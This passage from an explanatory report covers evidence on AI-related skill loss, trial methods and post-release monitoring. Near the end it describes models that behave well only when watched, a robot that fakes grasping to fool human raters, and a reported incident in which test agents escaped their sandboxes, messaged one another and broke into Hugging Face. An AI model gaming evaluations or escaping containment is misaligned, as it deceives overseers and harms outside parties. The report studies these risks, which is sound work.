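The study was observational, so AI is only one possible cause of the decline. Detection may have drifted over time or varied with the season. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The patients examined without AI in the later period were only some of the centres' patients and may not have been typical. The odds of finding an adenoma were about 27% lower in the later period, and 31% lower after adjusting for characteristics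 such as age and sex, but adjustment can't correct for differences that nobody recorded.

Detection fell most in centres that had started with higher rates, Budzyń and colleagues told The Hospitalist. Chance could explain part of this, because a centre that has an unusually good three months tends to do worse in the next three. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also points out that the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, and argues that this is hard to reconcile with real skill loss. But a study of this size could easily miss a modest fall in either.

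Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may have kept their ability. Internazionale's *Se l'intelligenza artificiale ci rende più incapaci* (2026) quotes the researchers' suggestion that continual use makes doctors less motivated, focused and responsible when they make decisions without AI. A doctor in that state could still find an adenoma if she looked harder.

A Norwegian trial tested what happens when doctors stop using AI completely. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian trial counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres instead of adenomas, so the rates in the table are not directly comparable between countries.

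| Doctors | Unaided, before AI | Unaided, while using AI for other patients | Unaided, after giving up AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | not measured |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | not measured | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | not measured | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group's unaided rate had changed significantly after adjustment for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may have been temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI when the researchers measured them. This fits the idea that the doctors had stopped looking as hard but were still able to do so.

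However, the Norwegian result does not rule out lasting skill loss. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a fall in detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. AI had not raised their detection rate while they used it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI (39.5%), but their first-phase and last-phase colonoscopies were about 17 months apart on average, so ordinary learning could have hidden some skill loss. Three of these seven doctors also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

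*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), another contrary study, reports that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

The evidence above covers months of use, but Qazinform's *AI tools may weaken professional skills over time, studies suggest* cites a study of accountants who had relied on automated software for more than a decade. When they lost the software, many had forgotten how to do some routine tasks.

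### Never acquiring the skill

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which would write the complete code if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

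The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors. Programmers without AI ran into more errors as they worked, and Shen and Tamkin think these programmers learned by fixing them. Diagnosing errors is the skill a supervisor most needs, because someone without it will struggle to tell when AI-written code is wrong.

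The trial didn't measure lasting effects, because the quiz came straight after the task. The AI users might have caught up the next time they needed Trio, or both groups might have forgotten most of what they had learned within a month. The researchers told participants to work as fast as they could for a flat fee, so they had less reason to learn than they would in a job. Nobody tested whether participants with low scores would miss more errors in AI-written code.

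Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They were learning one new tool, and the trial can't show how AI would affect someone who learned to program with it from the beginning. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with coding agents, which require less thought from the user than a chat assistant does.

People in other experiments also struggled soon after AI help ended. In a mathematics experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants worked through 12 problems with or without AI, then three more without it. Those who had used AI solved fewer of the last three and skipped more than those who had not. Part of this gap may come from differences in who remained in each group. More people appear to have dropped out of the group without AI, and the screening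 for basic ability could not detect weak participants who had submitted the AI's answers.

People may also fail to notice how little they have learned. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes a game scored by how many of 64 discs a player holds. Players with AI help finished with 27.3 discs on average, against 21.5 for players without it. In later rounds without AI, the players who had received help did not do reliably better than the others, but they rated their own success higher.

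A manager could make the same mistake. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people later did worse without AI than their results with it had suggested. A hospital that judged its doctors by their assisted work would tend to overestimate how many of them could take over from the AI.

### Leaving a skill unused

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They distinguish this from deliberately handing over a task, as people do with a calculator.

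The researchers ran three experiments with questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In one well-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people answered seven such questions alone, and another 238 could consult GPT-4o if they wished. The researchers secretly made GPT-4o give the correct answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest.

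| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| AI available, and set to be right | 71.0% |
| AI available, and set to be wrong | 31.5% |

Participants consulted the AI on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People with access to the AI were also more confident in their answers (77%) than people without it (65%), even though about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

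The 79.8% figure probably overstates surrender. The AI's wrong answers were ones people tend to reach on their own, and people without AI got more than half of the questions wrong. Some participants who appeared to follow the AI may have made the same mistake without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm the AI did.

Access to this unreliable AI helped on balance. If it is right half the time, people with access answer about 51% of questions correctly, compared with 46% for those without. If people used the AI in the same way whatever its accuracy, access would help as long as the AI was right more than about 36% of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be rational. Participants may have trusted ChatGPT on a short puzzle out of a sensible habit that the researchers exploited.

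In the third experiment, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each question whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. The rewards and feedback improved accuracy in general, but wrong AI answers still reduced it. Participants with rewards and feedback were right 64.2% of the time without AI and 45.5% of the time when the AI was wrong. The control group was less accurate in both cases, at 42.4% and 30.7%, but the gap was smaller.

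None of the experiments tested whether people became worse at reasoning, because none compared participants' unaided ability before and after using the AI. Participants did score lower when the AI misled them. The more immediate danger for oversight is that even a fully qualified doctor may approve a wrong dose because she never worked out the right one.

### Ways of working that preserve learning

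Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of their AI group and sorted 24 of the 26 programmers by how they used the assistant.

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
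| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the top three rows average about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers without AI, while the 12 in the bottom three average about 33%. The two people with the highest average had the AI write the code and then asked it questions, so having the AI write the code did not in itself prevent learning. Those who used AI to fix errors had the lowest average and were also the slowest.

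These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working. A curious programmer may both ask more questions and learn more from any task, so telling everyone to ask questions might help less than the table suggests. Anthropic makes no causal claim about the patterns.

A randomised school experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, with nearly 1,000 mathematics students, provides better evidence that design matters. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, reports that an ordinary chatbot raised students' scores by 48% while they practised with it, and that a tutor that encouraged students to work on the problem raised scores by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had never had AI. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), the tutor largely removed that harm, which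 is a smaller benefit than the practice scores would suggest. Tsipursky also mentions a workplace study in which inexperienced employees seemed to retain what they had learned with AI, so assistance doesn't always leave people less capable.

### Skills people can afford to lose

Some skills are worth giving up. In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) reports that Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, hopes awareness of skill loss will make people consider which skills to keep and which to outsource. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz partly because they expect remembering exact syntax to matter less as AI tools spread. The skills worth keeping for safety are those a person needs to notice a failure or take over. A doctor can forget how to format a discharge letter, but must still recognise when a drug is dangerous for a patient with failing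 kidneys.

How much a lost skill matters also depends on how often people have to work without the AI. Suppose AI did cause the 6-point fall in Poland, and that doctors using the tool find adenomas in an extra 3% of colonoscopies. The centre then finds adenomas in more patients overall than it did before AI only if it uses the tool in more than two-thirds of colonoscopies. If the tool adds 6 points, the threshold is half. A hospital that provides AI on some days and not others could end up worse off than one that always or never provides it.

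Doctors who use an AI system full-time get no practice working without it before it fails. The Straits Times notes that aviation partly addresses this problem by encouraging pilots to fly by hand occasionally. Mitchell and colleagues propose similar practice exercises for people who oversee AI agents.

Trainees need a different arrangement because they have no skill to maintain yet. A review in *Nature Medicine* proposes that medical students first learn basic skills without AI, then learn to judge its answers, and only then use it under a mentor's supervision, according to the Russian technology site ixbt (*ИИ-помощники могут мешать новичкам учиться*, 2026). The reviewers also warn of "mis-skilling", in which a trainee learns an AI's mistake as fact. They acknowledge that there is no direct evidence yet of these effects in medical training, and that they rely on theories of learning and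 early results from other fields. There is also no agreed remedy yet for trained doctors who lose their skills, according to Mori, quoted in Internazionale.

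## How safety is measured when people are part of the test

Hospital managers who are worried about their doctors' skills have to test the doctors, which is harder than testing a model. A researcher can ask a model the same question a thousand times, starting afresh each time, but a doctor remembers the last case. Doctors may also pick up ideas from colleagues in the other experimental group, or leave before the experiment ends.

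Alignment researchers avoid most of these problems by leaving people out of their experiments. This makes the experiments cheaper and easier to repeat, but the results describe only the models. Deployment researchers can find out what happens to the doctor and her patients, though usually more slowly and with less certainty.

### What each method can establish

Alignment researchers rely mainly on four methods.

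| Method | What goes in | What researchers measure | What it can establish | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training experiment | Copies of a model trained in different ways | Differences in how the copies behave | That a change in training caused a change in behaviour | A small or artificial setup may not resemble the training of a released model |
| Deliberately flawed model | A model trained to have a known fault | Whether a test finds the fault or a remedy removes it | Whether the test or remedy works on that fault | A planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident |
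| Study of model internals | The model's internal activity as it processes text | Patterns that track an idea, and what changes when researchers alter them | That a pattern influences the answer | The explanation may cover only part of what the model computed |
| Static benchmark | Fixed questions | The share of acceptable answers | How models compare on those questions | The questions may have appeared in training, and nobody has to use the answers |

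Researchers might make a deliberately flawed model by training a copy of the hospital's assistant to omit allergies from every summary for one ward. They would then ask colleagues who don't know about the flaw to test the model. If the tests find nothing, the researchers know that they missed the flaw. With an unmodified model, the same result could also mean that there was no flaw to find.

Deployment researchers add people, or something that stands in for them.

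| Method | What goes in | What researchers measure | What it can establish | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | The system, and a second model that plays the user | How whole conversations turn out | Which failures appear over many turns | The simulated user may be clearer and more patient than a real one |
| Randomised trial | People assigned by chance to work with or without the system | Outcomes in each group | The system's average effect on those people | The trial may be too small or too short, or the volunteers unusual |
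| Field study | People doing their ordinary jobs | Errors, outcomes and working habits | Whether the system works in that workplace | Other things may change at the same time |
| Usage records | Logs of what users and the system did | Common requests, approvals and problems | How people use the system, and how often | The logs rarely show what happened next, or what would have happened without the AI |

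Simulated users cost almost nothing, but in Bean's trial of medical advice, simulated patients did not predict the failures that the researchers saw with real people. A researcher could tell the simulated patient to be vaguer, but would need to study real people to learn how vague it should be.

Researchers in both fields use random assignment when they can. If a coin flip decides which doctors get the assistant, the two groups differ only by chance in everything else, so a large difference in results probably comes from the assistant. In training experiments, researchers can get the same benefit more easily by making two identical copies of a model and changing one thing in one of them.

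### A null result in a biology laboratory

Language models now beat experts on some written tests of laboratory biology, raising fears that they could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that ability helps people do laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025.

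Researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that might have blocked some answers. Participants received goals but no instructions. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a type of virus commonly used in gene therapy.

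Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). These results don't prove that AI is no help to beginners. The ratio between the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data fit reasonably well with models cutting a beginner's chance of success by three-quarters, from 6.6% to about 1.6%, and also with models multiplying it by 2.6, to about 17%.

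The interval is wide because so few people finished. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they observed, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of how many people a trial needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

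n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

By this formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part, to detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

On the other measures, people with models tended to do better. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, though this difference could be due to chance. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis of all five tasks in the study, including two simpler ones, estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison, although it uses much more of the data.

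The chat records help explain the modest effect. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

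Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Most participants were undergraduates, and 40% of those with access to AI models never uploaded an image for help. A determined attacker might be more skilled and would be more motivated. The attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, both of which the trial provided. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but had no authority over its design.

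### When people refuse to work without AI

METR's trial of software developers measured speed rather than safety, but it shows how badly people can misjudge what AI does for them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They described each task and forecast how long it would take, then a coin flip decided whether they could use AI for it.

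Setting the tasks in advance matters because some earlier studies counted lines of code or completed changes. AI can raise those counts without getting more work done, for example by writing longer code that does the same thing.

| | Change in time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
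| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

If a task took 100 minutes without AI, the developers thought it took 80 with AI, but on average it took 119. The true slowdown could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. These developers knew their projects extremely well and had high standards for code, so the AI was less useful to them than it would be to a newcomer. Becker and colleagues say the result does not show that AI is useless in other settings.

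Skilled people can be wrong about whether a job took more or less time, so a survey that asks doctors whether AI has made their work safer is weak evidence.

METR (2026) tried to update the result with newer tools. The second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. Tasks took those ten developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR calls this "only very weak evidence" about how much AI's effect had changed, mainly because of which developers took part and which tasks they submitted.

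By then, many developers did not want to do half of their work without AI, so some refused to join. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 by hand, explaining, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts three of them to two hours each and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 24 of the 100 hours. If she withholds two of those three from the trial, the measured saving on the remaining eight tasks is 8 hours in 80, or 10%. If she withholds all three, the measured saving is zero. The coin flip is still fair and the result is correct for the tasks she submitted, but it no longer describes her work as a whole.

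METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some developers, so METR can't tell how much of the refusal was due to enthusiasm for AI. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that they had to do without AI, and one finished none. Others ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

METR thinks developers were probably getting more of a speedup from AI by early 2026, partly because participants said so. This is plausible, but as METR acknowledges, the first trial is a good reason to distrust such reports. Its ideas for better experiments include making them shorter, paying participants more, and giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none, but even more people might then refuse to take part.

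A hospital could face the same problem. If its doctors come to depend on the assistant and won't work without it, nobody can measure its effect by comparing their work with and without it. A trial is easiest to run before people rely on the tool, but a year later both the tool and its users will have changed.

Records of ordinary work can fill part of the gap. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, describes data from the software vendor Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but bugs per developer, incidents per code change and time spent reviewing code had all grown several times faster than output. Bugs and incidents bear more directly on safety than speed does. But nobody randomly assigned these teams to use AI, and a developer who writes more code will tend to produce more bugs even if the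 code is no worse.

### A tool tested in working clinics

The studies at Penda Health in Kenya examined AI Consult, a tool that clinicians used in ordinary care. It checks a clinician's notes each time she moves on from an important field in the patient's record, and shows green for no concern, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. She must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but can keep her original decision.

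*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* reports a trial in which Penda gave an AI decision support tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic in early 2025. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool then rated the notes from 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among the clinicians who had it. Treatment errors occurred in roughly 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

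Penda also ran the tool silently for the clinicians who did not have it, recording the alerts they would have seen. The comparison showed that in the first month, clinicians who saw the red alerts left the flagged problem unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, almost as often as clinicians who never saw them. Penda made the tool faster, coached clinicians, recruited respected colleagues to promote it, and showed each clinician how they ranked. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed at about 40% in the other group.

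The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, to 13% afterwards. The tool used the same model, GPT-4o, throughout, so testing the model alone would have missed this change. But Penda changed several things at once, so the study can't show which helped. Some of the faults appeared only in use. The tool had worked well in testing but slowed down badly once many clinicians used it at the same time, so its advice arrived too late.

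The main weakness is that the raters saw notes rather than patients. A clinician who writes more because an alert prompted her to may get a better rating without giving better care. The raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of only 0.22 to 0.29. Random disagreement usually makes a real difference harder to detect rather than creating a false one, so the finding may well be sound, but it depends on a loose definition of error.

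Ratings of the notes by two OpenAI models showed larger reductions in treatment errors, of 19% and 22%. OpenAI also made the model inside the tool, so the tool and the raters may apply similar standards for a good note. The company also funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis. All the clinicians with the tool who answered a survey said it had improved their care, but such confidence can be mistaken, as it was among METR's developers. Patients' reports did not differ significantly between the groups, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

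Researchers can check the quality of care more directly. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two Nigerian clinics drafted a care plan and could revise it after seeing a model's feedback. Physicians at the clinics examined the same patients and assessed both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. Laboratory tests for common conditions provided a further check that did not depend on anyone's notes.

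Agweyu and colleagues later ran the randomised trial at Penda that found no significant change in how often treatment failed. They had designed it to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. Their interval runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large benefit and a large increase in failures are both unlikely. The biology trial's result was also not significant, but it rules out much less because its interval runs from about 50 fewer successes per 1,000 people to about 107 more.

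The researchers also randomly assigned the trial's 103 clinicians, rather than its 9,691 patients, to work with or without the tool. This made the two groups of patients more likely to differ by chance. One clinic contributed 329 patients with the tool and 24 without, while another contributed 90 with it and 585 without. This imbalance probably helps explain why the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, while the estimate adjusted for clinic and clinician was lower. The trial therefore relied more on statistical adjustment than it would have if each patient had been assigned separately.

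WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said. Her story is compatible with the trial's results, because a few such cases would barely change the average. The trial might not have counted this case, since it followed patients for only 14 days and a child with an undetected heart defect could seem well for longer.

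### Studying conversations without reading them

Trials can include only a few thousand people, while AI companies hold records of millions of conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic analyses these records without having staff read them. The system works in five steps:

1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
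2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then groups similar answers. It discards groups with too few conversations or accounts.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
4. Another model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
5. A model sorts the groups into broader categories, which analysts can browse.

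An analyst using Clio might see that many people ask for help with drug doses, but would not see any individual question. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing, though real conversations are probably messier. Analysing 100,000 conversations costs about $49, so a company could repeat the analysis every week.

Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final summaries of 5,000 real conversations, but they offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone might extract private information from such summaries. Users therefore have reason to want outside tests as well as the company's own.

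When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check. Anthropic can then trace results to individual accounts, and authorised staff may read conversations flagged as violations. Anthropic found a network of accounts producing search engine spam this way, although none of the conversations broke the rules on its own. It also used Clio to find that its safety classifiers had been wrongly flagging people who wanted help with job applications, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

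The privacy rules limit what Clio can find. If the minimum group size were 50 and an assistant omitted an allergy in 30 conversations out of a million, the pattern would not appear in the results. Clio also covers only the conversation, so it could show that a doctor asked about a dose, but not whether she prescribed it or what happened to the patient. The published results leave out business customers, so they don't cover hospitals that buy Claude. A hospital that runs a model on its own servers, like the one Yuksel studied, holds the records itself and could do a similar analysis.

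### Three tests of the same application

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to combine laboratory and field evidence in a programme called ARIA, short for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI. It puts the same application through three kinds of test:

- In model testing, evaluators use prepared prompts to check whether the application does what its developer claims.
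- In red teaming, testers try to make it break its rules.
- In field testing, ordinary people use it for realistic tasks.

ARIA's pilot used low-stakes tasks, such as planning meals, giving travel advice and discussing television series without giving away the plot. The television task stands in for protecting more important information.

Evaluators could first have the hospital's assistant summarise prepared charts, then count the allergies it left out. A red team could then try to get it to reveal another patient's record. Finally, doctors could use it on an ordinary shift while researchers recorded which of its mistakes the doctors caught. If the assistant did well on the prepared charts and badly on the shift, the hospital would know to look at what the doctors asked it and how they read the answers.

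The three results can't be combined into one number. If red teamers succeed in 10 of 100 attempts, that doesn't mean 10% of users will cause the same failure, because most users aren't trying to. Field testing also has the usual limits of volunteer studies. Watching volunteers plan meals for an afternoon can't show how someone will use an assistant after a year, or how carefully a doctor will check its answers when a patient's life depends on them.

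### Weaknesses of both kinds of evidence

Rare harms require enormous trials. The table applies the earlier formula to harms of different frequency.

| Rate of harm without AI | Rate with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 290 |
| 2% | 3% | 3,800 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 235,000 |

In Agweyu's trial, about 0.3% to 0.4% of patients died or went to hospital. The researchers estimated that they would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in these outcomes, and decided not to extend the trial. A smaller study can find no harm even when a tool harms some patients. The first Penda study found no case of harm caused by the tool's advice in 20,589 visits with the tool. Even if staff had noticed and reported every case, the true rate could still be about one in 7,000 visits, or nearly 60 patients harmed a year across Penda's 400,000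 annual visits.

Alignment researchers can run 100,000 tests far more easily than researchers who need human participants, but they often test few models. Gringras's 60,112 responses came from only six models, which is enough data to describe those six but very little evidence about models in general. A study with few clinicians has the same limitation, even if it includes thousands of patients.

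Trial results also go out of date quickly. Two new models came out during the biology trial, one of them four days before it ended, and the researchers published their results six months later. The last patients joined Agweyu's trial in July 2025, and the results appeared on 26 June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). Alignment results go out of date too, but researchers can often rerun a benchmark on a new model within days. They can't repeat the biology trial that quickly, because its participants attended for about 22,600 hours in total.

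Some findings about people should last longer than findings about a particular model. A newer model might give better advice than GPT-4o, but clinicians could still ignore its alerts until someone coached them. A hospital can therefore learn more from how staff behaved in an old trial than from the exact size of the benefit.

Volunteers differ from the people researchers want to learn about. The biology trial needed beginners who could attend five days a week for two months, and METR's second trial lost some of the keenest AI users. Alignment experiments use prompts rather than volunteers, but they have a similar problem because the questions researchers write may look nothing like the ones users ask. People may also be more careful when they know someone is watching, and some models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

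Finally, companies hold much of the best data. Tamkin and colleagues themselves say that competition discourages companies from publishing usage records, even when publishing would serve the public interest. Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's figures on how people use Claude, or choose which questions it investigates. A hospital can still run a trial on its own wards without the vendor's help, provided that the contract allows it to publish the results. Alignment researchers outside the companies may be worse off. They can study the internals of openly available models and plant faults in them, but they can't inspect the internals of a closed model or see how its developer trained it.

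## What can be learned after release, and what cannot

A trial with a few thousand people will almost certainly miss a harm that occurs once in a million uses. A popular assistant may reach a million uses within a day, so developers treat release partly as a way to find failures that no trial could. They do find some, but they learn little about conditions that have not come up yet, and some failures are too damaging to wait for and learn from afterward.

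### Learning by release

The developer first gives the system to a small group, monitors how they use it and collects reports of problems. The developer then fixes the faults and admits more users. Yuksel's hospital followed a simple version of this when it let 28 physicians try its assistant for a month before opening it to everyone.

OpenAI calls this approach *iterative deployment*. It argues that nobody can predict in a laboratory all the ways people will use or abuse a system, so developers have to learn some of them from real use. Gradual release also gives the public time to get used to the technology, which is much of what Critch liked about the release of GPT-4.

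Learning from failures after release works only if the failures are visible, survivable and reversible. The flattering GPT-4o update roughly met these conditions, since users complained within days and OpenAI restored the earlier version in about a day. But the rollback could not undo any decisions people had already made on the model's advice. Likewise, switching off the hospital's assistant would not help a patient who had already taken a drug it wrongly prescribed.

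### What a clean record rules out

Suppose an assistant fails with probability *p* on each use, and each use is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. The table shows the bound for the hospital's pilot, its first five months of general use, and a much larger release, assuming no serious failures in any of them.

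| Uses without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 476 (the pilot) | 1 in 160 | 6.3 million |
| 14,910 (five months across the hospital) | 1 in 5,000 | 200,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 333,000 | 3,000 |

Even if one stage has no failures, a next stage *k* times as large could therefore have up to about 3*k*. A tenfold expansion could result in about 30 failures, whether the earlier stage had a thousand uses or a billion. A hospital can tolerate 30 badly formatted letters but not 30 fatal doses, so how fast it should expand depends mostly on how bad a failure would be.

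The bound is also too low if monitoring misses failures. If monitors catch only a share *s* of them, the bound after *n* uses with no detected failures is about 3/(*ns*). If monitors caught only 13.6% of failures, the same share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, a million uses with no detected failures would be consistent with up to about 22,000 failures per billion uses.

Uses may not be independent either. Suppose 10,000 doctors each use the assistant 100 times, and it fails only with an unusual records system. Each doctor either has that system or doesn't, so the million uses amount to 10,000 tests. As many as 3 doctors in 10,000 could have the system, and the assistant might fail every time they use it.

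Correcting a model after release creates another difficulty, because a clean record describes the version that people used. A developer who replaces the model has to show that the old evidence still applies or start a new record.

### When conditions change

The 3/*n* bound assumes that future uses will resemble past ones. Suppose the assistant does serious harm only when it has a particular opportunity, which arises in one use in ten million. There is a 90% chance that a million uses include no such opportunity. The hospital then connects the assistant to its prescription system, and the opportunity arises in one use in a thousand. If the assistant does serious harm at half of these opportunities, a billion uses will bring 500,000 failures, far above the limit of 3,000 calculated from the clean record.

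This can happen with an ordinary software fault. A model that pursues its own goals would be worse, because it might behave well only when little is at stake or people are watching. Its clean record would reflect how carefully people had watched it, and observing more uses of the same kind would not help.

Such a model would need some *evaluation awareness*, the ability to recognise a test. Very simple programs can acquire something like it. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) describes a researcher who tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and eliminated any that reproduced faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop reproducing in response, so they passed the test while their reproduction kept getting faster everywhere else. Selection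 favoured organisms that passed the test, without any of them planning to deceive anyone.

Korzekwa, writing for the research group AI Impacts, used this example in a broader argument. Under what he calls the product safety model, a developer builds a system, evaluates it, and either releases it or sends it back for more work. The model suits a car's brake line, because a faulty one endangers the public only once the car is on the road. He gives two reasons for thinking it fails for advanced AI.

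One reason is that nobody can yet reliably predict how a finished AI will behave later from how it behaves in testing. He gives the example of a simulated robot that was trained with human feedback to grasp an object. It learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The other reason is that a capable AI could do serious harm by getting access to systems outside the test while its developer is still building and testing it.

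The first objection also applies to monitoring after release, which records only past behaviour. But monitoring covers real users and tasks, which no laboratory test fully reproduces. The second objection was mostly a prediction in 2023. Korzekwa accepted that rules modelled on product safety might still be useful alongside others, especially early on, and did not propose a complete alternative.

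### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 his prediction came true at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access. But the sandboxes shared an internal service for installing software. Agents used this service to leave one another messages and then, through previously unknown flaws, to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

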